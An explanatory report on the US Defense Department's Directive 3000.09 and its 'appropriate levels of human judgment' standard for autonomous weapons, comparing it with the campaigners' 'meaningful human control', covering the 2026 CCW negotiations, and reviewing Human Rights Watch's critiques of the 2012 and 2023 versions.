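# "Appropriate levels of human judgment": the Pentagon's standard for autonomous weapons and its outside critics

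## What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" require?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the US military's internal policy on weapons that can select or attack targets with some independence from the people who use them. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on November 21, 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023. Both versions require weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 text, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the phrase has been a centerpiece of the US position in UN talks on autonomous weapons.

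CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the policy within 90 days. Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft bill that would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The directive binds the Pentagon's own organizations, including the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. Because it is departmental policy, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, but must notify the defense committees within 30 days of a change, according to the *Defense Primer* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which writes neutral briefings for Congress. The directive's 2023 version covers weapons from design and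 purchase through testing and use in the field. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or mines.

### Three kinds of weapon

The 2023 glossary classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon counts as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), this definition arguably covers Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s.

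An operator-supervised weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The US Navy's Phalanx, a large Gatling gun that has protected ships since 1980, is the usual example. A sailor normally controls it directly. When more missiles are coming in than a person can track, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode (Michael Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive for 2023.

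A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage" targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. In the case of the Javelin anti-tank missile, an operator identifies the target and the missile homes in on it. A semi-autonomous weapon can also find and track potential targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, and time the shot, so long as the operator still decides which targets to engage.

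Missiles that lock on to a target only after launch are classified by tactics as well as hardware. They count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on.

The phrase "specific target group" caused more trouble. The 2012 version did not define it. The 2023 definition covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank, so a drone sent to destroy any tank of a given model is autonomous even if an operator chose the model. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the 2023 text. It doesn't settle every case. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical drone swarm launched at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may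 still attack them individually as members of the original formation.

### The wording of the standard

Under the 2023 version, the design of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must leave commanders and operators able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 sentence used "shall" where the 2023 sentence uses "will", but the two are otherwise the same.

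This is first of all a design rule, requiring that the weapon allow people to exercise judgment. A separate paragraph covers their conduct in a given attack. It requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to act "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise this judgment.

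The standard calls for judgment over "the use of force", which is broader than a single shot. Its wording doesn't require a human decision about each target, and it covers commanders as well as operators, so the person exercising judgment may be someone who approved the mission well before any weapon fired. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile with AI targeting, used where the enemy has cut off communications. A commander authorizes the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and the missile then searches for a target that its software recognizes, with no way for anyone to call it back. Horowitz counts both the authorization and the launch as human judgment, and sees a smarter seeker as the only change from present missiles.

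Horowitz also describes a harder case, an uncrewed combat aircraft that a commander has authorized to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone. The aircraft launches missiles when it identifies bombers. Here the human judgment lies in the commander's decision to use force and to send that aircraft on that mission. Horowitz accepts this too, provided testing has shown that the software can accurately target the right aircraft. On this reading, the standard requires an informed human decision before the use of force, with a person accountable for it, which is a clearer minimum than the directive's own sentence provides.

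### Why "appropriate" has no fixed meaning

Neither glossary defines "appropriate", and the omission was deliberate. In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the US mission to the UN explained that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. The US delegation gave its reasons at more length in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the expert group on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

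The delegation wrote that "appropriate" is "a flexible term" because no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context. The right level can differ across weapons, domains and types of warfare, and operational settings. It can even differ between functions of the same weapon, since computers perform some functions better than people do, while people should keep performing others.

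The delegation's examples of low human involvement are defensive. Phalanx, the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot air defense system all have autonomous functions that help target incoming missiles, and they can hit those missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. The delegation expected such cases to become more common as the technology improves. So the amount of human involvement that counts as appropriate can shrink over time without any change to the standard's wording.

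Patriot is an awkward example because elsewhere in the paper the delegation mentions the system's accidental shoot-downs of friendly aircraft. The delegation concluded from studies of those accidents that failures often come from operator error, and that better training and adherence to procedure could prevent such failures. If so, the level of judgment a weapon allows depends heavily on how well its crew understands it.

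Other examples concern judgment that people exercise in advance. Engineers might program a weapon to operate only inside a set area, such as an enemy headquarters complex. Its use would resemble artillery fire on an area that is itself a lawful target. Or they might equip it to detect a signature that civilian objects generally lack, such as the emissions of a military radar. The machine does not have to assess whether its target is lawful in either case. The United States left that assessment with the commander, along with the other judgments that the law of war demands, including whether the expected harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain.

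The paper also gives an example of too little judgment, in which an operator controls every aspect of a weapon but only presses a button by reflex to approve each strike the system recommends. The delegation says that this operator exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". A weapon could therefore fall short of the standard even if a person approves every strike. The paper gives no example of an autonomous weapon that would fall short, so the lower limit is hard to locate for the weapons people worry about.

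CRS quotes the 2018 definition of "appropriate" and adds its own reading of "human judgment". It explains that judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon, but does require "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" people will employ it, including a human determination that the use will be careful and lawful. The phrase "how, when, where, and why" is CRS's own and appears in neither version of the directive. The closest official wording is in the 2018 paper, which describes technology that lets personnel set the parameters for "when, where, and how" they deploy force. CRS's summary of the government's position is fair, but a program office could not test a weapon against it. The distinction between judgment and control also separates the US position from "meaningful human control", the standard that campaigners prefer.

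### The duties that give it content

The directive lists testable obligations as sub-paragraphs of the judgment standard. In the 2023 version, the services must put hardware and software through rigorous checks and realistic trials. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The 2012 version used the verb "ensure", and Scharre calls the new wording a softer requirement. The 2023 glossary also adds that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission.

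The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and geographic area that match what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version contained only the time limit. Scharre reads the 2023 text as ruling out any autonomous weapon without limits on time and geography.

Such limits are needed because circumstances can change after a commander decides to attack. In the 2018 paper, the US delegation gave the example of a cease-fire reached after a commander has authorized an attack but before the weapon strikes. Even a hit on the authorized target could then count as an unintended engagement. But neither version sets a maximum time or area. The limits are whatever the commander and operator intend, so a commander who intends a long search over a wide area has met the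 requirement as written.

The remaining duties concern the people who use the weapon. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, and the 2023 version of the directive added, as an example, that it should be clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The interface must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must write, and periodically review, training and doctrine that teach operators and commanders what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The 2023 version also added that the technology and its data sources must be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain them. Scharre connects this requirement to deep learning systems, which often lack those qualities.

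### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three top officials before formal development and again before fielding, on top of the ordinary checks for any weapon. Under the 2023 version four groups are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, and that target equipment only
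- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again with equipment as the only target
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack

The judgment standard covers all of these weapons, including those exempt from the review. Being left off the list does not mean a weapon is banned. For example, a supervised weapon that targets people has to go through the review.

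| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Approval before fielding | The same three | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
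| Who may request a waiver | The three approving officials, joined by "and" | Any of the four approving officials, joined by "or" |
| Who may grant it | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| Legal review under a waiver | Still compulsory | The waiver clause has no exception for it |

Before development, the reviewers verify that the weapon's design has what commanders and operators will need to exercise appropriate judgment, given how the military plans to use it. Before fielding, they verify that the weapon's capabilities, interface, doctrine and training have been shown to allow that judgment. In practice, then, three officials decide what counts as "appropriate" for each weapon under review and each use.

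The Deputy Secretary can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Under the 2023 text, a waiver covers the review and its checklist, but not the judgment standard or the separate paragraph requiring the services to conduct legal reviews. The missing exception in the last row of the table therefore matters less than it first appears. Congress has since required notice of any waiver, according to CRS.

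### "Human in the loop" and the CRS quotations

Pentagon officials sometimes describe US policy as requiring a "human in the loop". Neither version of the directive contains the phrase, and Horowitz writes that the drafters left it out on purpose. In Horowitz's view, the phrase implies continuous human oversight at the tactical level, which even existing conventional weapons lack. The United States does commit to keeping a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, but in a different document, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

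CRS uses the loop phrases as informal labels for the three kinds of weapon, which may prolong the confusion. Its March 2026 primer also mixes the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive. It quotes the definition of an autonomous weapon with the 2012 wording, "a human operator", instead of the 2023 wording, "an operator". It also uses "human-supervised" instead of "operator-supervised". But it quotes the limit on geographic area, which appears only in the 2023 version.

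Whatever the objections to deleting "human" before "operator", the change in meaning is small, because both glossaries define an operator as a person and the revision kept the phrase "human judgment". CRS's outdated description of the senior review matters more in practice. CRS says the review covers certain "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", which was true in 2012, but since 2023 a semi-autonomous weapon has needed the review only if it also has an autonomous mode.

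## How does it differ from "meaningful human control"?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British disarmament group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. The group proposed it in an April 2013 paper on British policy, five months after the Pentagon issued the first version of the directive. The group wanted governments to guarantee such control over every individual attack.

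Article 36 reasoned from two cases that it expected almost everyone to reject. In one, a machine applies force with no human control at all. In the other, a person presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation. The word "meaningful" excludes the button-presser. By 2016 the group had listed what such control needs:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
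- accurate information for the user about the intended result, the workings of the weapon and the place of use
- timely human judgment and action, with the ability to step in before it is too late
- people who are accountable for the outcome

The group tied these elements to the legal concept of an "attack". The law of war requires people to make certain judgments about each attack, including whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Article 36 therefore objects to a weapon that moves from one attack to the next without a new human judgment. It also objects to stretching the word "attack" to cover everything a weapon might do over a wide area and a long time.

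### The Red Cross and the campaign

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes international humanitarian law, which US documents call the law of war. In May 2021, it asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, along with human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off. The recommendations refer to "human judgement and control" over a specific attack but do not contain the phrase "meaningful human control".

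The ICRC has since moved closer to the campaigners' vocabulary. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argued that testing and predictability are essential to making human control "meaningful". The full phrase appears in the title of its November 18 statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026). But the ICRC's proposed bans and limits would work just as well without the phrase.

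The ICRC also uses "control" more narrowly than the word might suggest. At the CCW expert group's last session, held from August 31 to September 4, 2026, the ICRC's delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

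The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, relies much more heavily on the phrase "meaningful human control." In September 2025, it called for bans and positive duties that would "reject the automation of killing" and keep meaningful human control over the use of force (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). It wants these rules in a treaty. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the coalition argued that meaningful accountability is possible only with such control. In *Box IV* (2026), it asked the expert group to delete words that presented testing and training measures as additional to states' legal obligations.

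### The two standards side by side

| | Judgment standard (2023 directive) | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| What people must keep | Judgment over the use of force | Control over attacks, with enough information and a chance to step in |
| Where the duty falls | Mainly on design, testing and training | On each attack, as well as on design |
| Legal form | Pentagon policy | A treaty, if campaigners succeed |
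| Weapons ruled out | No category | Weapons that people cannot meaningfully control; the ICRC and the campaign would also ban those that target people |
| Who sets the bar | Senior Pentagon officials, weapon by weapon | States jointly, though each would apply the rule to its own forces |

The two standards differ less than they seem to over where the duty falls. The 2023 directive's limits on time and area are a form of control over the attack, even though the judgment standard doesn't use that word. Article 36 also cares a great deal about design, because a user can't control an unpredictable machine.

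The two standards differ much more over prohibition. A treaty along the lines the ICRC proposes would permanently ban some categories of weapon, which the directive does not do. A weapon that fails the directive's judgment standard may need a better interface, more testing or a different plan for its use.

### Why the United States resists "control"

The button-presser also appears in the US delegation's 2018 paper to the expert group, as an operator who has plenty of control but exercises almost no judgment. Article 36 used nearly the same case to show that control has to be meaningful. The example is therefore a good argument against requiring only "human control", but a weak one against Article 36's standard, which already excludes operators who act by reflex.

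A better US argument is that requiring manual control could reduce accuracy. If a ship's automatic defenses hit incoming missiles more reliably than a gunner does, a rule that protected manual control for its own sake could lead to more misses and more civilian deaths. The ICRC's approach largely addresses this concern, since a commander can control a weapon's effects without steering it.

Another worry is that "control" will come to mean constant supervision. Israel, which sided with the United States on several points at the 2026 session, argued that the phrase "human judgment and control" strongly suggests that meaning. In its view, people can exercise judgment by designing a system, setting its operating limits, planning a mission and deciding whether to activate the system. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defense, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely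 to have time to intervene meaningfully.

Norway replied, in the same United Nations transcript, that its wording did not imply constant control. If the law requires a person to make a judgment at some point, that person must then be able to apply it to the weapon. A decision before launch may sometimes be enough, but if circumstances change, the duty of constant care calls for a reassessment. Norway took that duty from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified.

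Norway's version works well for Singapore's example of an air-defense system. The crew makes its judgment when it switches on the automatic mode, so nobody has to approve each shot, and the crew can switch the mode off if an airliner enters the area.

Campaigners object that the word "appropriate" in the US wording lets the Pentagon set its own standard. This describes the directive accurately, since the officials who approve a weapon also decide how much judgment is appropriate for it.

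But the word "control" would not fix this by itself. In September 2026, Russia told a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference that human control is important for compliance with the law, and that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. The statement appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Because a state can endorse human control and still decide for itself what that requires, campaigners need detailed rules at least as much as they need the word "control".

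### Is either phrase less vague?

Article 36 conceded in 2016 that "meaningful" needs further definition, but said the same of alternatives such as "appropriate" and "effective". It preferred "meaningful" partly because the word expresses a general principle, whereas "appropriate" depends on context. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on systems that by their nature operate without meaningful human control. It accepted "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as another name for such control because it considered the idea more important than the label.

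Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to define "meaningful human control" in a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They proposed three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and design, testing and training allow them to control the weapon effectively.

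This is close to the directive's own list of duties, which is unsurprising since Scharre led the drafting of the 2012 version. It omits the ability to intervene after launch, which Article 36 wanted. Horowitz and Scharre left that out because soldiers have long used weapons they cannot call back, and a definition that most past weapons would fail does not identify what is new about autonomous ones. On their reading, a weapon could meet both standards with little change, and the dispute over the two phrases would be mostly about law and politics.

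Dan Saxon, a legal scholar, raised the opposite worry in a 2016 book chapter on the 2012 directive, arguing that the growing speed of autonomous weapons, and the military advantage it brings, would marginalize human judgment. Once engagements move faster than people can decide, people can exercise judgment only beforehand, when they design the weapon, set its limits and decide to launch it. The directive's wording permits this and doesn't restrict how early or how general that judgment can be.

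Meaningful human control gives more guidance here because its criteria include whether the user's information still fits the situation and whether anyone can step in. But it sets no numerical limit either. In 2026 the ICRC's delegate noted, to reassure reluctant states, that even the detailed measures in the CCW draft set no maximum area or time. A commander under either standard would therefore have to decide how large an area is too large.

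### An illustration: one munition, two kinds of target

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then flies into it. In a hypothetical example, a commander sends one to search a 10-by-10-kilometer area for two hours. It will attack anything that emits the signal of a certain enemy air-defense radar. The operator can call it off as long as the radio link holds.

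Under the 2023 directive this is an autonomous weapon, because the commander chose a type of radar and the software chooses which individual radar to attack. It is an offensive weapon that uses explosive force, so it is not exempt from the senior review. It would have a good chance of passing, because the commander has decided that force is justified, set the area and time, and picked a signal that civilian objects generally don't emit.

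Article 36's elements lead to the same conclusion, provided the commander knows what else is in the square, such as an apartment building next to a likely radar site. The ICRC's limit on targets doesn't rule out a military radar, because it is a military objective "by nature", like a tank or a warship. The ICRC contrasts such objects with a civilian bus that has carried soldiers but may be back in civilian use by the time of the strike.

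Suppose the commander extends the search to 100 kilometers on each side and twelve hours. The directive's time and area rule still allows this if the commander intends it. But the case that the commander has meaningful human control is weaker, because the commander knows less about the larger area and that knowledge is older when the munition strikes. Reasonable people could disagree about when control stops being meaningful.

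If the munition were used in the original square with software that looks for people carrying rifles, no rule in the directive would forbid it. The same three officials would review the weapon and have to ask whether the software can recognize a wounded soldier, a surrender or an armed civilian. A strict panel might well refuse, but a later panel with better test results could approve the same idea.

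The ICRC would ban the munition whatever the tests showed. In its working paper, it says it is difficult to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering fighters. It also warns that police forces and armed groups could acquire them. The campaign's opposition to automated killing would also rule the munition out. Article 36's four elements do not ban targeting people, but they would be hard for the munition to meet, because detecting a rifle-shaped object gives the user very little information about the person holding it.

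### What states agreed in 2026

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) combined the rival vocabularies in its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated December 18, 2025, which calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Appropriate" and "judgement" echo the US standard and "control" echoes the campaigners', but "meaningful" is absent. The meeting page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists a September side event whose title refers to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

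The December draft specified what its formula requires. States should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage on its own, and the duration, area and number of those engagements. They should prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, and ensure that they can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself. They should also restrict it to "military objects". In August 2026 the ICRC complained that the latest draft, from July, no longer included the restriction to military objectives by nature and did not ban targeting people.

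At the final session, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Kingdom, Israel and Japan supported the new order. The UK delegate said that armed forces use many kinds of control, only some of them human, and that the essential thing is human judgment in applying the law. Pakistan objected that if "human" described only "judgment", a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself.

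Pakistan also explained why the word order mattered. By its account, the United States had proposed that people give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed that but asked what "giving effect" requires. If it means only acting with care, a diligent commander has met the obligation whatever the weapon could do. Pakistan wanted the commander to be able to constrain the weapon as well. The directive's design rules address part of this, but a commander's intentions still define the limits.

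The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. When the chair presented it the following week, both the chair and the US delegate described the agreed elements in terms of control and human judgment, according to the United Nations transcript. The US delegate praised them as "critical advances in our collective thinking". The United States has thus joined a consensus on a text that treats control as necessary, though its own directive does not explicitly do so.

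The concession is limited because the elements are not binding. According to a United Nations transcript of September 4, Türkiye stated before the adoption its understanding that control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law. Austria regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.

The chair recorded the agreed understanding that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and it selects targets from that class, it remains an autonomous weapon. The 2023 directive makes the same distinction, so both texts would cover the radar-hunting munition.

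The harder decision was whether to turn the elements into a treaty. Russia and the United States, among others, opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law suffices, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, while the Peruvian diplomat chairing the committee proposed finishing by 2028. Midway through the November review conference, Stop Killer Robots ran the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

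The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Overnight talks broke down on November 21 over Russian objections, according to a Guardian story summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). States settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Since all 128 parties must agree, the United States can still block any text that would make "control" a stricter test than its own.

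## What did Human Rights Watch criticise in the 2012 and 2023 versions?

Human Rights Watch, an international advocacy group, co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign in 2012. With Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, it reviewed the directive's first version in April 2013 and its second in February 2023. Most of the group's complaints are accurate to the directive's text, but a few are not. The group's biggest misreading, in 2013, favored the Pentagon.

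### April 2013: the "moratorium"

On November 19, 2012, the two groups published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". They meant weapons that select and attack targets with no human input, or with too little supervision to make a practical difference. The Pentagon issued the directive two days later, almost certainly not as a reply, since departments don't draft and clear policies that quickly.

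Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* welcomed the first public policy on autonomous weapons by any country. It also credited the Pentagon with listing ways the weapons might fail, including software errors, jamming and enemy decoys.

They concluded that the directive was "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, valid for up to ten years. They based this on paragraph 4.c of the 2012 version, which lists the uses that need only ordinary approval. For autonomous weapons without a supervisor, the list allows only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The groups interpreted this as a prohibition on lethal uses outside the list, and the senior review in paragraph 4.d as a way to waive it.

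The text doesn't support this. Paragraph 4.d specifies who must approve the remaining weapons but contains no presumption that those officials will refuse. Six days after the directive's release, Mark Gubrud's *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had described it as, at first glance, "a stony rejection" of the call for a ban. Gubrud's reading was more accurate. The two groups' more hopeful reading also appears in Stop Killer Robots' *New US policy*. The groups and the campaign also credited the directive with requiring a human "in the loop", a phrase it does not contain.

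### The gaps they named in 2013

The groups found a second loophole within the senior review. Enclosure 3 of the 2012 version lets the Deputy Secretary waive most of the reviewers' checklist in cases of "urgent military operational need", a phrase that, as they pointed out, the directive never defines. But they overstated the risk when they warned that a weapon could then proceed without some of the testing and design safeguards. The waiver, like the one in the 2023 version, covers only the senior review and its checklist, while paragraph 4.a and Enclosure 2 require testing separately.

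The groups also doubted that testing could provide the assurance the Pentagon wanted. The 2012 version says that testing and training will "ensure" that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries", but testers can't easily reproduce an enemy who keeps changing tactics. The groups thought it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to prove in advance that a weapon would protect civilians in all circumstances. Citing the roboticist Noel Sharkey, they added that even a rule limiting autonomous weapons to attacking equipment could endanger civilians, because fights between robots are unpredictable.

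They asked whether one operator managing a dozen supervised weapons could meet the judgment standard in paragraph 4.a. They accepted that "appropriate" was hard to define in 2013, but thought the Pentagon would have to define the term if it pursued ever greater autonomy.

Paragraph 4.e allows sales and transfers abroad under existing export procedures. The groups objected that the United States would lose exclusive control of exported weapons, and that an abusive government could use them against its own people. Paragraph 2.a limits the directive to the Pentagon, which leaves out the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), even though the CIA has carried out drone strikes. Under Section 7, the policy would expire on November 21, 2022 unless the department renewed it within five years. The groups feared that officials would let it lapse, especially if China or Russia moved ahead quickly. They urged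 the United States to ban fully autonomous weapons and to lead other states toward a treaty.

### February 2023: what changed in the criticism

Ten years later, Human Rights Watch and the clinic wrote that the directive does not absolutely prohibit the development, production or use of any autonomous weapon, and they no longer described it as a moratorium. The lack of an absolute prohibition is easier to see in the 2023 version because it replaces the list of permitted uses with a list of weapons exempt from the senior review.

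On the day of the release, a Pentagon official called the update "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The groups largely agreed, and their main complaint was that the update changed so little. The Pentagon had kept the basic structure of a policy written before the UN talks began, although more than 70 countries by then wanted a treaty with prohibitions.

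| Complaint | Clause in the 2012 version | Clause in the 2023 version | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate" is undefined | 4.a | 1.2.a | Both |
| Officials can waive the senior review | Enclosure 3, section 2 | 4.2 | Both |
| Transfers abroad are allowed | 4.e | 1.2.e | Both |
| The CIA and other agencies are not covered | 2.a | 1.1.a | Both |
| The policy could lapse | 7 | None | 2013 only |
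| Realistic testing may be unfeasible | 4.a.(1), Enclosure 3 | 1.2.a.(1), Section 3 | 2013 only |
| Fights between robots are unpredictable | 4.c.(3) | 1.2.d.(4) | 2013 only |
| "Shall" became "will" | 4.a | 1.2.a | 2023 only |
| "Unintended engagement" is narrower | Glossary | Glossary | 2023 only |
| References to "loss of control" are gone | 4.a.(1)(c) and elsewhere | 1.2.a.(1)(c) and elsewhere | 2023 only |
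| "Ensure" became "sufficient confidence" | 4.a.(1) | 1.2.a.(1) | 2023 only |
| The public can't see how reviews work | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | 2023 only |

The groups no longer based an argument on the directive's expiry because the Pentagon had amended the directive in 2017, making only administrative changes, and replaced it in 2023. They still noted that departmental rules call for an update or cancellation within ten years.

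Human Rights Watch had also changed its demands. Instead of a single ban on fully autonomous weapons, it now wanted one ban on weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, another on autonomous weapons that target people, and rules for other autonomous weapons.

### Objections that the text answers

Deleting "human" before "operator" changed little, since both glossaries define an operator as a person. The groups noted the deletion but rightly made little of it. They quoted the 2023 definition in the same sentence, and the International Human Rights Clinic inserted "[person]" after "operator" in its own summary.

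Human Rights Watch did not mention a larger deletion. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost their communications link, they would not attack targets that "an authorized human operator" had not already selected. The Department of Defense removed this clause in 2023. A drone meant to pick its own targets when the link drops now counts as having an autonomous mode, so it would normally need the senior review anyway. But the old rule also applied to drones that might do this through a fault, and those are now covered only by the general duties on testing and failures.

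The change from "shall" to "will" in the 2023 version is trivial. The groups worried that "shall" expresses an obligation and "will" only a prediction. A Pentagon official told them at a briefing on January 30, 2023 that the change was not intentional, and "shall" is against the department's style guide. The 2012 version already used "will" for the testing duties.

The objection to the 2023 definition of "unintended engagement" is weaker than it first appears. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" unintended persons or objects, while the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. The groups inferred that the Pentagon would now try to avoid targeting civilians by mistake, but not to avoid damaging infrastructure that civilians depend on. The official replied that the change was meant to broaden the term.

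Neither side mentioned the end of the definition, which the groups left out of their quotation. In both versions it includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. In 2013 the same groups had called those words the most significant part from a humanitarian perspective. The 2023 version also requires the senior reviewers to verify, before development, that a weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". The 2012 checklist had no such item.

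The complaint about "control" is partly right. Some of the deleted phrases referred to hijacking ("loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties"), and the 2023 version still covers that risk as unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system". It also still requires "operator control" over the choice of targets for semi-autonomous weapons. But other 2012 passages referred to loss of control in general, which could include a weapon that goes wrong without outside interference.

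The official said the deletion was partly for technical accuracy and partly because people had asked how "control" differed from "judgment". This supports the groups' suspicion that the edit fits the US position in the UN talks, though the edit changed the weapons' legal treatment very little.

### Objections that survive

The directive still doesn't define "appropriate". The groups also complained that it doesn't make clear who decides what is appropriate. The text answers this better than they allowed, because it requires senior reviewers to verify that each weapon they review meets the standard. For exempt weapons, the services must meet the standard in their own designs, without that outside check.

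The Pentagon's 2023 additions on AI ethics don't fill the gap. The first of the five principles calls for personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which repeats the undefined word "appropriate". The last is more useful because it requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. But political support for the principles, one of which is "equitable", has weakened. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared "Gone are the days of equitable AI", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

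"Sufficient confidence" is a weaker promise than "ensure", as the groups said, but it may also be a more honest one. The groups themselves doubted in 2013 how much testing could prove, so a promise to "ensure" good performance probably went too far. The problem with the new phrase is that it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient, much as "appropriate" leaves them to decide what level of human judgment is enough.

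The 2023 version also keeps the waiver, and "urgent military need" is no better defined than the 2012 phrase. The groups could have criticised the waiver more strongly, since the 2023 version lets a single official request one.

They also did not discuss a new exemption from the senior review. The 2012 version exempted supervised defensive weapons only if they protected crewed bases or platforms from sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 version also exempts those that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, whether or not the attack is sudden or massed.

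The transfer clause is almost the same in both versions. It requires each sale to follow existing procedures and adds no new condition, such as a promise from the buyer to apply the judgment standard. The groups' statement that the directive "does nothing" to curb proliferation is fair if they mean that it adds nothing to the controls that already existed.

The gap in coverage is also real, although no Pentagon directive could have closed it. In 2023 the groups extended their criticism from the CIA to law enforcement and border control, and asked for a government-wide policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) meets a small part of that request. It covers the intelligence agencies and requires the AI they adopt to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct it. It doesn't apply the judgment standard to those agencies, and it doesn't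 cover domestic policing.

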